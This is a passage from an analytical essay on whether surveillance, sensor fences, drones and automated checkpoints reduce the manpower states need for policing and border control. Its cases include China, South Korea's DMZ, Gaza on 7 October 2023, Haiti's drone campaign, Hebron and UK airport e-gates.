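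Some systems have performed far worse than the example. Salon cites an investigation by The Markup and Wired into Geolitica, software that predicted crimes for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Of its 23,631 predictions for 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. If officers had spent 15 minutes on each prediction, they would have patrolled for at least 59 hours for every correct one. Geolitica is old and predicted crimes rather than dissent, but organised opponents would presumably try harder than burglars to avoid fitting a pattern.

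### Face recognition and police hiring

Contrary to what Xinjiang suggests, an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people, so a commander would have fewer officers to win over. The best statistical evidence for this comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of face recognition purchases by local governments across China.

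The study combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Only about one in four episodes were protests; the others were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras would therefore be misleading, since the places with the most cameras would also have the most unrest.

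To get around this, the study used weather conditions that make unrest more likely and that the police do not control. It estimated how much unrest such weather produced in each prefecture, and found that the weather produced less where the police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between prefectures) in earlier purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. This reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no difference. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the effect either, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run local governments.

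Police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits the idea that software replaces some officers on the street but requires people to analyse its output.

Lower hiring may not shrink the force much. The average prefecture in the data hired about 59 police a year, or about 20,000 across all 344 prefectures. Even if they had all stopped hiring for a year, the drop in recorded hires would have equaled only about 1 percent of China's police. The hiring figures may also leave out assistant police on informal contracts, who made up most of the recruits in Xinjiang.

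The study is compatible with what happened in Xinjiang, because the authorities there had a different aim. Most local governments wanted to prevent unrest, and identifying a few participants may be enough for that. The authorities in Xinjiang wanted to examine and re-educate a large part of the population. Software that reduces the number of patrols elsewhere can therefore produce thousands of visits a week in Xinjiang.

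### When fear does the work

Surveillance can also save labour by making people behave as if they were being watched. Those who avoid protests and forbidden topics give the police nothing to follow up. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "dictator's dividend" and think the effect extends well beyond what the machines can detect. Fear of being watched may partly explain the fall in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found, though their data cannot show whether people stayed at home or the police stopped them in advance.

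The saving in police work depends on people knowing how to stay out of trouble. Bulletin No. 20 covered anyone who had used Kuai Ya since July 2016, so deleting the app in June 2017 did not protect users. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ICIJ, said that not knowing when you are "not OK" was part of how the terror worked. This uncertainty may frighten people into obedience, but it does not shorten a list based on what they had already done.

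Fear can also wear off. Iran installed cameras to identify women who broke the Islamic dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler who had dismissed the riot police because cameras kept the streets quiet would have had no one to use against the protesters.

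## Guarding borders and fixed sites

Machines can guard a fence more easily than they can watch a population, because almost anyone who tries to cross the fence is a suspect. South Korea plans to cut the number of soldiers guarding its frontier with the North from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, although the sensors meant to replace them failed field tests in 2025 and 2026. Israel had already reduced its troops behind a barrier full of sensors when thousands of attackers broke out of Gaza on 7 October 2023. Sensors reduce the number of people needed to keep watch, but enough people still have to arrive in time to stop the worst attack.

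### How a sensor fence works

A fence stays in one place, so engineers can run power and data cables to it, aim the cameras once and test each sensor on the ground it will cover. Batteries and jamming matter much less than they do for drones. The software's task is also simpler than it was in Xinjiang, because it has to tell a person from a deer but doesn't have to work out which people are opponents, except at gates, where guards must let some people through.

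A typical system works in five steps:

1. A vibration sensor, radar or thermal camera detects movement.
2. Software classifies it as a person, an animal or something else, such as a branch.
3. If it could be a person, the system alerts a control room and turns a camera towards the spot.
4. An operator looks at the picture and decides whether the alarm is real.
5. The operator broadcasts a warning, fires a remote weapon or sends soldiers.

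Automating the first three steps replaces soldiers who would otherwise watch the fence all night. The fourth step takes few people as long as alarms are rare. The fifth is harder to automate, because a remote gun can shoot at an intruder but cannot search the area, make an arrest or repair the fence.

South Korea has been trying to automate part of the response for about twenty years. Samsung Techwin presented a sentry gun called the SGR-A1 in 2006, and the army tested it in 2010 in the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between the two Koreas. The army has said little in public about how well it worked. The army has since planned remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers for guard posts it is rebuilding inside the DMZ, according to Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. When North Korean troops cross the border line, the South responds with warning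 broadcasts and then warning shots. Some people who cross are defectors, whom South Korea wants to take in alive, so soldiers have to go and fetch them.

### South Korea's plan

The 22,000 soldiers serve at the general outposts, a chain of positions along the fence at the southern edge of the DMZ. The frontier is about 250 kilometres long, so there are 88 soldiers per kilometre, and the plan would cut that to 24. If they work in three shifts, the number on duty would fall from about 29 per kilometre to 8, only slightly more than the number of infantry per kilometre in Ukraine's forward positions.

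The government is making the cut mainly because it is running out of soldiers. South Korea's active force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and the number of men eligible for conscription could drop to 100,000 a year by 2045. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) forecasts a fall in the number of conscripts from 220,000 in 2025 to about 160,000 in the coming years. Ahn Gyu-back, then the defence minister, said it was "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with troops. Even if he was right, the shortage doesn't show that sensors can do the soldiers' work.

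Even if the plan fully succeeds, it will free only 16,000 people, about a seventh of the number the armed forces lost in those six years. The army might gain more from changing who guards the fence. Brigades from the front-line divisions now take turns there. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the army will set up the first two permanent guard units on 1 October 2027, followed by dedicated guard brigades if those work well. The combat units stationed behind the fence could then spend their time training for war.

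Other parts of the reform only move work from the army to other employers. The Korea Times reports that private companies will take over more of the guarding of rear bases, and that the Coast Guard will watch the coast. The army will shrink, but the country will need just as many guards unless the new employers can do the job with fewer people.

The plan also has to last through changes of leadership until 2040. Ahn has already left office, and *Six new four-star generals* (Hwang, 2026) names Kang Shin-chul as the current minister.

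### The trouble with false alarms

South Korea already has a sensor fence, which it built in stages in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The fence has repeatedly given false alarms and broken down, according to a newspaper report on the defence budget (전, 2026, *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 '올스톱'*). It also missed a North Korean man who crossed in November 2020, and soldiers found him about 14 hours later (Lim, *Ahn Cheol-soo*). The politician Ahn Cheol-soo asked what would have happened if an armed force had come the same way.

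Newer equipment has helped in some places. The army finished installing a set of thermal cameras in December 2024, and the procurement agency told the defence publisher Janes that the cameras had reduced the weaknesses caused by false alarms and ageing equipment. The agency bought the cameras, so it is not a neutral source.

The main upgrade, worth 465 billion won (roughly $300 million), would replace almost the entire system with one that uses AI to tell people from animals. The army is counting on it to make the cut in guards possible. Three companies reached the field tests in 2025, and all failed. Two tried in 2026, and both exceeded the limit on false alarms, an average of five a month for every 500 metres of sensor, even though the testers did not count alarms set off by animals, wind or rain. The tests ran only from June to November, so the equipment is still untested in a Korean winter.

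But checking false alarms can't be the whole problem. At the permitted rate, the frontier's 500 sections would produce 2,500 false alarms a month, or about 82 a day. If two soldiers spent an hour on each one, about seven people would be occupied at any moment. Ten times as many alarms would occupy about 70, far fewer than the 16,000 guards the government wants to do without.

A bigger problem is probably that soldiers stop trusting the system. After a few weeks of false alarms, a patrol may respond more slowly or not at all. Commanders who expect the sensors to break down will also want to keep people watching the fence, and then they have paid for the sensors without reducing the number of guards.

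In November 2026 the parliamentary defence committee voted to cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5 billion, which 전 expects to keep the main work from starting that year. The procurement agency is reportedly considering whether the requirements are too strict. The committee wants requirements that match conditions in the field, which could well mean stricter ones. Relaxing the limit would get the fence built sooner but make it riskier to send the guards home.

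Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reports that the defence ministry has only about 500 of the 50,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI software) it says it needs, and nowhere to put many more. This shortage seems a less serious obstacle than the failed tests, because the 50,000 chips are meant for military AI in general. Recognising a person in a camera picture takes little computing power, and small chips on Ukrainian drones already do comparable work.

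### Gaza, 7 October 2023

Israel completed its barrier around Gaza in 2021. It was about 65 kilometres long and combined a high fence and an underground wall with radar, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Soldiers in control rooms watched the screens and could fire the guns, so the army needed fewer patrols and fewer troops stationed along the fence.

The army's own inquiry found that it had posted fewer troops on the border because it trusted the barrier, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews. *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* (Koo 2026), a South Korean newspaper column, adds that many of the guards had moved to the West Bank. Only 767 soldiers were at the border that morning, according to reports cited by Middle East Eye. That is about 12 per kilometre, more than South Korea would have on duty under its plan.

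The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday. According to the news agency JNS, the army found that about 5,500 people had entered Israel through 114 breaches in the fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. There were seven attackers for every soldier at the border, though they did not all cross at once, and there were fewer than seven soldiers for every breach. Early in the attack, Hamas knocked out many of the cameras, communication links and remote guns, so the control rooms could no longer see what was happening or do much about it.

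Hamas fighters had killed many of the local commanders by seven o'clock. The division responsible for the border remained overrun until about half past twelve, according to TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe* (2025). For six hours, then, no nearby reserve was strong enough to retake the area. The attackers killed around 1,200 people and took 251 captive.

The official findings put more blame on people than on equipment. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that the army had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do. An army official quoted by JNS said that nobody had treated a large ground invasion as a real threat, that intelligence had failed to warn in time, and that the idea of a defensible border had created a false sense of security. A later review of the inquiries spread the blame across the whole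 chain of command. According to Israel National News, it faulted the operations staff for not preparing for a surprise war and the Gaza Division for not adjusting its deployment or raising its alert level. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* likewise describes the chief of staff's assessment of that review as an account of systemic breakdowns.

The barrier arguably did what its designers intended by closing off the tunnels, and Ynetnews reports that this forced Hamas to find another way in. But a fixed defence gives an opponent years to study it, and Hamas had been discussing a large attack since 2014, according to the German broadcaster DW. DW also quotes a harsher verdict, "We shouted 'cyber' and fell asleep at the wheel", which seems to blame too much trust in technology.

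The army does not appear to have published how many troops have guarded the border since the attack. That number would be hard to compare with the 767, because Israel invaded Gaza within three weeks and many soldiers in the area were there to fight a war.

### Why the reserve sets the number

A fence only delays an intruder, so the soldiers who respond have a limited time to get there:

**time to travel = delay at the fence − time to detect and check**

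On a hypothetical 60-kilometre border, a fence delays an intruder for 10 minutes, and the control room needs 4 of those minutes to detect and confirm the movement. In the remaining 6 minutes, a response team driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 3 kilometres. Each team can therefore cover 3 kilometres in either direction, or 6 kilometres of fence, so the border needs ten teams. If detection and confirmation took 7 minutes, it would need twenty. Good software can shorten this step, which reduces the number of responders needed as well as the number of watchers.

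Suppose the government used to keep ten guards on duty per kilometre of a 60-kilometre border, or 600 in total. With a relief factor of five, it employed 3,000. Sensors let it replace them with ten operators and ten teams of four, so 50 people are on duty and 250 are employed. Headcount falls by 92 percent, and on an ordinary day the border is at least as well guarded as before.

If attackers break through in 114 places, as they did at Gaza, and it takes 30 soldiers to stop them at each, the government needs 3,420 soldiers within a few hours. The old force would have supplied most of them, because its off-duty guards slept nearby and could have fought. The new force has 250. When the government cut the guards who kept watch, it also cut its reserve, perhaps without noticing, because nobody had listed the off-duty guards as a reserve.

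It can avoid this by keeping other soldiers close to the border. They cost less than guards on a fence because they don't have to stay awake in shifts and can train or repair vehicles while they wait. But they must be able to reach the border. Koo wants South Korea to prepare routes for bringing troops forward from the second line before it thins out the first. That seems a better response to Gaza than keeping all 22,000 guards, who could hardly stop a North Korean invasion by themselves. South Korea has large combat units behind its frontier, and its plan includes mobile response units, so it is less exposed than Israel was, as long as it doesn't send those units elsewhere after a few quiet years.

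Remote weapons could make the reserve smaller, since they are already in place when an attack starts. Israel's experience suggests they are least dependable when they are most needed. Attackers can easily locate a fixed gun in advance, and a gun that needs an operator is useless once the link to the operator fails. Fixed guns that fired without an operator would not need that link, but they would still be easy to locate, and they would also shoot defectors and lost farmers.

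The same arithmetic applies to a government guarding palaces, arsenals, power stations and broadcasters against its own population. Sensors around a perimeter can replace guards in towers, as Liebert and Miller found with jails. If a government keeps ten guards on duty at each of 100 sites, and each post takes five employees to fill, it needs 5,000 employees. If sensors let it keep two guards at each site and a shared reserve of 300, it has 500 people on duty and needs 2,500 employees, half as many as before.

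The saving depends on few sites needing help on the same day. The reserve can send 30 people to each of ten sites, but in a national uprising with crowds at 50 sites, it could send only six to each. Sharing a reserve also concentrates power, because 300 armed people with vehicles and a single commander are much better placed to attempt a coup than a thousand guards scattered over a hundred sites.

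## Drones against crowds and armed groups at home

Haiti's government has used explosive drones to kill well over a thousand people since March 2025, most of them reportedly gang members. The task force that flies the drones has 129 members by one count. About a year into the campaign, gangs still held most of the capital. The government has since won back some streets by sending in thousands of police and soldiers. Drones have a similar limit at protests, where they can watch people and drive them off, but officers still have to block the street and make arrests.

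### Why crowds take so many police

Police facing a crowd need people to form lines across streets, to surround the crowd if they want to hold it in place, to wait in reserve and to make arrests. The number needed to surround a crowd depends on the length of its edge. With one officer per metre around a circular crowd:

**officers in the ring = 2 × √(π × people in the crowd / people per square metre)**

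At two people per square metre, surrounding a crowd of 10,000 takes about 250 officers. A crowd four times as large takes only twice as many, about 500. Ten separate crowds of 1,000 would take almost 800, over three times as many as one crowd of 10,000. In a city, the police can often close a few streets and use buildings to block the other sides. But a single row of officers would not stop people who pushed, so the lines may have to be several deep.

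The number of officers needed for arrests depends on how many people the police want to remove. If four officers spend half an hour taking each person away, 200 arrests take 400 officer-hours, or 80 officers working for five hours. Those officers cannot hold the police line at the same time.

A drone probably reduces the need for reserve officers more than for any others. Suppose a crowd could leave a square by six streets, and the commander keeps 50 officers in reserve on each. If a drone shows which way the crowd is moving, two groups of 50 might be enough, as long as they can get through the traffic. If the crowd splits up and leaves by all six streets, the commander would still need all 300.

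A drone can also film a person throwing a stone, so that police can identify them later with face recognition. Police may then need fewer officers to make arrests at the protest, but they still have to make those arrests later. A drone with a loudspeaker can order people to leave without an officer coming within earshot.

Israel dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. Both also used forces on the ground. Israeli soldiers, including snipers, lined the fence, and Haryana blocked the highway with police, paramilitaries and concrete barriers. Gas dropped from a drone can reach the back of a crowd, but people can return once it clears unless someone is there to stop them.

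### Sending a drone to an emergency call

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and other American departments have copied them. The drone often arrives before a patrol car and shows an operator what is happening. If a person reported as suspicious has left or the alarm was false, no officer has to drive there. At protests, drones mostly assist the officers on the ground rather than replace them.

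The number of jobs drones save depends on how many calls they settle without an officer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city sends drones to 20,000 calls a year and one in five needs no officer. If each of those 4,000 calls would have taken two officers an hour, the city saves 8,000 hours, the work of between four and five employees. But keeping one drone pilot on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so the city would respond faster with about as many staff as before. If the drones settled half the calls, they would save the work of more than 11 employees, clearly enough to justify the programme on headcount alone.

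Most of the police calls that a drone can resolve on its own are ones where nothing has happened or the incident is already over. Someone still has to go in to stop a fight inside a flat.

### Haiti's drone campaign

Haiti is a much harder test, because the government is using drones against armed groups that hold parts of its own cities. The gangs became extremely powerful after the assassination of President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. According to a UN report, one in four Haitians lived in areas the gangs controlled (described in Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*, March 2026).

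Haiti's government set up its drone task force in 2025, outside the normal oversight of the police. It combines Haitian police officers with contractors from Vectus Global, the security firm of Blackwater founder Erik Prince. They fly small quadcopters with explosives strapped to them. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs made much use of drones themselves, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. The government therefore had almost sole use of drones, an advantage that neither side has in Ukraine.

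Drone strikes in Haiti killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, or about nine per operation, according to a Human Rights Watch report quoted by Small Wars Journal. The pace was rising, with 57 of the operations after the start of November. The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, together about 5 percent of the total, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026).

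BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), from the UN office in the country, counts 1,149 people killed in security operations between January and March 2026, 626 of them on the ground, which leaves 523 killed by drones. If those 523 deaths were spread evenly over the quarter, about 400 came after Human Rights Watch stopped counting. Adding these to its count gives roughly 1,600 people killed by drones by the end of March. The UN's public summaries for the next two quarters do not separate all drone deaths from those on the ground, so the total by December 2026 is unclear, though it must be higher.

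The summaries do give figures for bystanders, meaning people with no link to a gang. The second-quarter figures come from BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and the third-quarter figures from UN News' *Haiti* (2026).

| 2026 | Killed or injured in security operations | Bystanders among them | Bystanders hit by drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,603 | 388 | 69 |
| April to June | more than 800 | at least 95 | 9 |
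| July to September | more than 800 | more than 16 percent | at least 14 |

The drones seem to have killed proportionally fewer bystanders than the ground forces did. In the first quarter, bystanders made up about 8 percent of those killed by drones and 25 percent of those killed on the ground. This may be because drone crews can watch a target before they strike, while officers in a gunfight have little time to choose their targets. Part of the difference may also come from misclassification, since a man who dies beside a gang leader is easily mistaken for a gang member. In October 2025 the UN human rights chief called the strikes disproportionate and probably unlawful. By August 2026 the UN had received no information that the authorities were investigating any of the casualties.

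### How few people it took

The Miami Herald reported that the task force had 129 members, according to Latin Times. If that was its usual size, it killed nearly ten people per member in less than eleven months. Vectus had almost 200 people in Haiti under a one-year contract, though some of them may have done other work. Even a force of 300 would be tiny in a country of more than 12 million people.

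But these figures leave out the police and soldiers who worked alongside the task force, which relied on them, and who did most of the killing in the first year. Security operations killed at least 3,497 people between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to UNOG's *UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach of gangs*. Drones accounted for only about a third of those deaths, though their share rose to nearly half in early 2026. Handling the explosives is also dangerous. In August 2025, a drone exploded by accident at a police base and killed two officers.

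The other forces are small too. *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 count by The Haitian Times.

| Force | People |
|---|---|
| Haitian National Police | about 10,000 |
| Brigade for protected natural areas | about 3,000 |
| Haitian army | 900 to 1,000 |
| Private contractors | about 200 |

El Salvador sent another 2,500 troops in the autumn. Not counting the UN-backed international Gang Suppression Force, these forces together come to about 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants, the same density as British India around 1930. Without the brigade, which has largely escaped the state's control, the density is 1.1. If it takes five officers to keep one on duty around the clock, the police could have at most 2,000 on duty at any moment in the whole country.

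The government is trying to recruit at least 4,000 more police, and over 3,200 had graduated by late October. To deploy them faster, it cut their training from seven months to less than four. It evidently thinks it still needs officers even though it has drones.

### Did the state get its streets back?

For most of its first year, Haiti's drone campaign did not reduce the territory gangs held. They still controlled 80 to 90 percent of Port-au-Prince, the capital, roughly as much as when the campaign intensified, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *What's Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti's Conflict?*. The drones had killed gang members, disrupted their command in some districts and made them fear attack from the air, but drones could not reopen schools or restore the courts.

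This overall share doesn't reflect some real gains. BINUH reports that by March 2026 gangs had withdrawn from five neighbourhoods, including Bel Air and Solino, and could not spread beyond the parts of the capital they already held. Some schools, health centres and markets reopened. The UN credits operations by the security forces in general, and it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to drones. They clearly helped in some places. A security operative quoted by Latin Times said that during one raid into a gang leader's territory, none of his men came out to fight. The Star-Telegram reports that the task force helped to briefly reopen a main road through the capital, but someone still had to clear the burned-out cars with an armoured bulldozer before traffic could pass.

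BINUH's *Intensification of Gang Violence in the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac Area* (2026) describes how pressure from the security forces drove many of the gang members into that plain, on the edge of the capital, where they fought other gangs for control. At least 613 people died there and in neighbouring Cité Soleil between March and July. Nearly a third of those killed or injured had no link to a gang.

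Other gang members waited, and between July and September they regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, two districts they had lost earlier in the year. A likely reason, from a report described in New Vision's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting* (2026), is that the security forces had to follow gangs to new places, which made it harder to hold the areas they had just retaken. Local sources told the UN that one gang attacked Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital, partly to spread out security forces that were already busy elsewhere. The police had too few people to cover every place at once, as they would against ten small crowds.

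The gangs also made themselves harder to hit by blasting holes through house walls so they could move around a neighbourhood without going outside, according to another Latin Times article, which cites the Financial Times. Haiti's finance minister, Alfred Métellus, told the Financial Times that drones could help only if thousands more security personnel were on the ground.

More people arrived in the autumn, and the government's position improved quickly. In November police retook the national football stadium, which gangs had held for two years, and Salvadoran soldiers now guard it, according to *Haiti Police Retake Stadium From Gangs* (Rojas, 2026). On 2 December, Haitian and Salvadoran forces and Vectus attacked Carrefour, a suburb whose police station had been unstaffed for over three years. They retook a power plant and the Coast Guard's headquarters, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch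 critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). The same day, the Gang Suppression Force announced that it had arrested 40 suspects north of the airport, which drones could not have done. By 4 December residents were returning to look at their damaged homes, and workers were clearing the streets around a large hospital, according to ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026).

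The drones had been killing and scattering gang members for a year and a half before the Salvadoran troops came, and without that the troops might have met much stiffer resistance. Haiti had so few police that almost any method would have left streets unguarded. The campaign suggests that a government with about one police officer per 1,000 inhabitants cannot make up for the shortage with armed drones alone. A government with five per 1,000 might get much more out of them, because it could leave officers behind in each district it cleared. It is too early to know whether the gains of late 2026 will last once the Salvadoran troops leave.

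### Ruling by fear from the air

Controlling a street means staying there and deciding who may pass, who may trade and who has to pay, which takes more than killing people. Haiti's gangs use people to do this. In the suburbs of Carrefour and Gressier, they killed residents who refused to pay to move between neighbourhoods or set up a market stall. In the capital, they stopped some people at random and searched their phones before killing them. The UN recorded that gang members shot 19 residents of central Port-au-Prince in early 2026 after accusing them of helping the police. A weekly drone flight does not protect residents who are thinking of informing, because they have to fear the gunmen on their street every day.

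A ruler whose money comes from an oilfield or foreign aid, and who lives behind a well-guarded wall, might reply that there is no need to control the streets. The drones only have to kill any group that grows strong enough to attack. A crowd that expected explosive drones might never gather, so the ruler would not need lines of police either. This approach would take far fewer people than governing, and Haiti's campaign shows that a few hundred could do the killing. British air control in Iraq sometimes came close to it.

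A ruler who wants very little from the population can give up the streets, but most rulers need some of what the streets provide. Haiti's gangs fought over the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac partly because two main roads cross it, linking the capital's container port and an oil terminal with the north of the country, according to UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). When the security forces went after the gangs' highway checkpoints, the gangs tightened their hold on the places where people collect money sent by relatives abroad. A ruler who gives up the streets leaves this income to armed groups, which can use it to buy rifles.

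The ruler would also need to know whom to strike. Gang members carry guns and gather at known houses, so drone crews can find at least some of them from above. They can't identify people who stop work or refuse to pay taxes this way, and killing strikers would not get their work done. Haiti's prosecutors went on strike over pay for more than three months from November 2025, at the height of the drone campaign, and killing them would still have left the courts without prosecutors.

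## Checkpoints, searches and arrests

A government that wants to control streets on the ground has to stop people, search them and sometimes take them away. Machines have become good at the identity checks this requires. At Stansted Airport near London in May 2023, ten officers ran 30 automatic passport gates, and six of them were assigned to travellers the gates had turned away. In the Palestinian city of Hebron, software cut an identity check from about half an hour to seconds, but the soldiers remained. Searches and arrests have changed less because somebody still has to open cupboards and hold suspects.

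### A checkpoint, step by step

| Step | What a machine can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block the way with a barrier or turnstile | Dealing with people who refuse or turn back |
| Identify | Match a face or number plate to a record | People with no record, or a wrong one |
| Question | Put set questions in many languages | Following up an odd answer |
| Search the body | Show where something may be hidden | Checking that spot by hand |
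| Search the vehicle | X-ray it for hidden spaces and dense objects | Unloading it and opening compartments |
| Decide | Apply a list or a rule | Exceptions, mistakes and emergencies |
| Release or hold | Open the gate or keep it shut | Taking the person away |

Suppose that, of the six people at the earlier checkpoint, one operates the barrier, one checks papers, two search and two stand guard. Cameras and an automatic barrier could replace the first two. The guards would still be needed in case of an attack, and the searchers would still be needed because a scanner only shows them where to look.

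Scanners can save more staff at large checkpoints than at small ones. If only one person in ten still needs a search by hand, ten lanes at one site might share a single pair of searchers. A checkpoint on a village road needs its own pair even if they search only three cars a day.

### Face recognition in Hebron

Israel's army controls H2, a part of Hebron where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) cites a UN count of 21 permanently staffed checkpoints there in 2019, six of them with turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition. Israel says such restrictions are for security, while Amnesty considers them part of a system of apartheid.

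Amnesty describes how a system called Red Wolf works at these checkpoints, based mainly on an Israeli commander's testimony, which two other members of the military corroborated. When a Palestinian enters and waits in front of the cameras, the software compares the person's face with a database and shows a soldier the result, often before the person has produced any papers. Depending on the record, the person may be allowed through to the exit turnstile, turned back, questioned or arrested. If the software finds no match, it adds the face to the database, and a soldier can link it to an identity card so that the system recognises the person next time.

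Red Wolf therefore speeds up soldiers' work but does not replace them. A related phone app, Blue Wolf, does the same for patrols. Before the army introduced it, a soldier who stopped somebody had to call an operations room, which passed the details up a chain of offices. *Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023) reports that the answer took 20 to 30 minutes, while armed soldiers stood guard. With the app, a soldier photographs a face or an identity card and immediately sees a colour: red for detain, yellow for delay, or green for let go.

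The army used some of the time it saved to collect photographs. Commanders set quotas and gave prizes, such as a film night off base, to the units that matched the most faces to identity cards. Some veterans said they had orders to make at least 1,500 matches a week. If each match took four soldiers two minutes, that would be 200 hours of labour a week, about as much as 120 identity checks took under the old system. Much of this work is temporary, since at that rate the army could register everybody in H2 in under six months. Maintaining the cameras takes labour for longer. One resident told Goodfriend that soldiers regularly walked through her living room to restart the cameras on her roof after power cuts or bad weather.

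The cameras also give soldiers new things to respond to. According to Amnesty International, one resident told the Washington Post that soldiers came when his daughter dropped a teaspoon from the balcony.

Israeli generals have promised that this technology will allow control with "minimal boots on the ground", but Goodfriend found that the number of troops patrolling Hebron's Old City had risen steadily since 1990. Because the rise began thirty years before Blue Wolf and the fieldwork ended in 2022, the study can't show how the software affected troop numbers in the long run. The army may also have chosen to make more checks with the same number of soldiers. But neither study describes the army withdrawing the soldiers from a checkpoint because of face recognition.

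### Passport gates at British airports

Britain's e-gates are a better measured case, and an easier one, because nearly everyone who uses them wants the system to work. A traveller puts a passport on a reader, a camera compares the traveller's face with the photograph on the passport's chip, and the gate opens if they match and there is no watchlist alert. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (2022), by David Neal, then the UK's independent inspector of borders, describes the staffing rules.

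Three kinds of officer work at the gates. A monitoring officer watches the gates on a screen and deals with alarms. A referrals officer questions people the gates reject. At larger sites, a roving officer walks along the queue looking for forged passports, trafficked children and anyone else who needs a closer look. A bank of five gates needs at least two officers. Since 2017, one monitoring officer has watched up to ten gates instead of five.

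The table compares these rules with the staffing at two airports visited in May 2023 for *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024). The Luton figures are for busy periods.

| Site | Gates | Monitoring | Referrals | Roving | Gates per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, small site | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum, larger site | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Luton | 15 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
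| Stansted | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3.0 |

Stansted also had three airport employees helping passengers use the gates. Guidance recommended at least two roving officers at both airports, so full staffing would have made the ratios slightly worse.

The number of gates per officer can understate the saving in staff if a gate handles more people than an officer at a desk. Suppose each of Stansted's 30 gates lets through 100 people an hour, and an officer at a desk could check 60. The gates, with a staff of 13 including the airport's employees, would then do the work of 50 officers at desks.

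The number of officers needed depends on how many people the gates reject and how long officers spend on each person. The Home Office's target was to send fewer than 8 percent of users to an officer. At 8 percent, the 30 gates in the example would send 240 people an hour to the referrals desk, and six officers could spend a minute and a half on each. If each person needed five minutes of questioning, the desk would need 20 officers. If two officers had to search each person for 15 minutes, it would need 120, far more than the 50 who could have checked everybody's passport by hand. A government that searches a large share of the people it stops will save little by identifying them automatically.

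Better face matching would not remove most of these referrals. Guidance for British officers said that up to 75 percent of rejections were for failed face matches, but a planned upgrade was meant to cut wrongful rejections to below 0.1 percent of users. Travellers would still be referred for other reasons. At Luton and Stansted, Neal found that many European travellers had been referred because the Home Office still held records of their old, unsuccessful applications to stay in Britain, even where a later one had succeeded. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, guidance updated in November 2026, lists other reasons for a referral, including missing digital travel permission and doubts about a traveller's documents, identity or right to enter.

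Automated gates can suddenly stop saving staff if a new rule requires a check they cannot perform. During the Covid-19 pandemic, travellers had to fill in a form that the gates could not check. Border Force, the agency that runs British border control, turned the gates off and checked everyone by hand, and long queues formed although few people were flying. A ruler who suddenly required a new pass or permit would have the same problem until the software could check it.

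The gates seem to have helped Border Force mainly by handling growth. More than 58 million travellers used them in 2019. At a minute each, checking that many people at desks would have taken about 550 full-time employees, not counting the time officers spend waiting for flights. Yet according to Neal, the Home Office recorded the benefit in staff time, "but not staff savings". Under a 2016 plan, the gates were expected to help absorb 5 percent more passengers every year while resources for operations fell 11 percent by 2020. In April 2020 a Home Office committee refused to close the installation programme until it had more evidence that Border Force had realised the benefits.

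Border Force is still extending its e-gate system. It had 293 gates in June 2026, according to a Home Office answer published by UK Parliament (2026). It let more children use them from July, partly to free up officers (*More children eligible for eGates in boost for families this summer*, 2026). At some airports, people can now pass without taking out a passport (the government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*). Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, wants "almost everybody" to go through an e-gate, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*. People the cameras don't recognise still go to an officer.

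None of these gates searches travellers, who have usually passed through airport security before their flight. The gates can therefore leave out the steps that need the most staff, whereas a checkpoint in a hostile town also has to look for weapons.

### Searching a house

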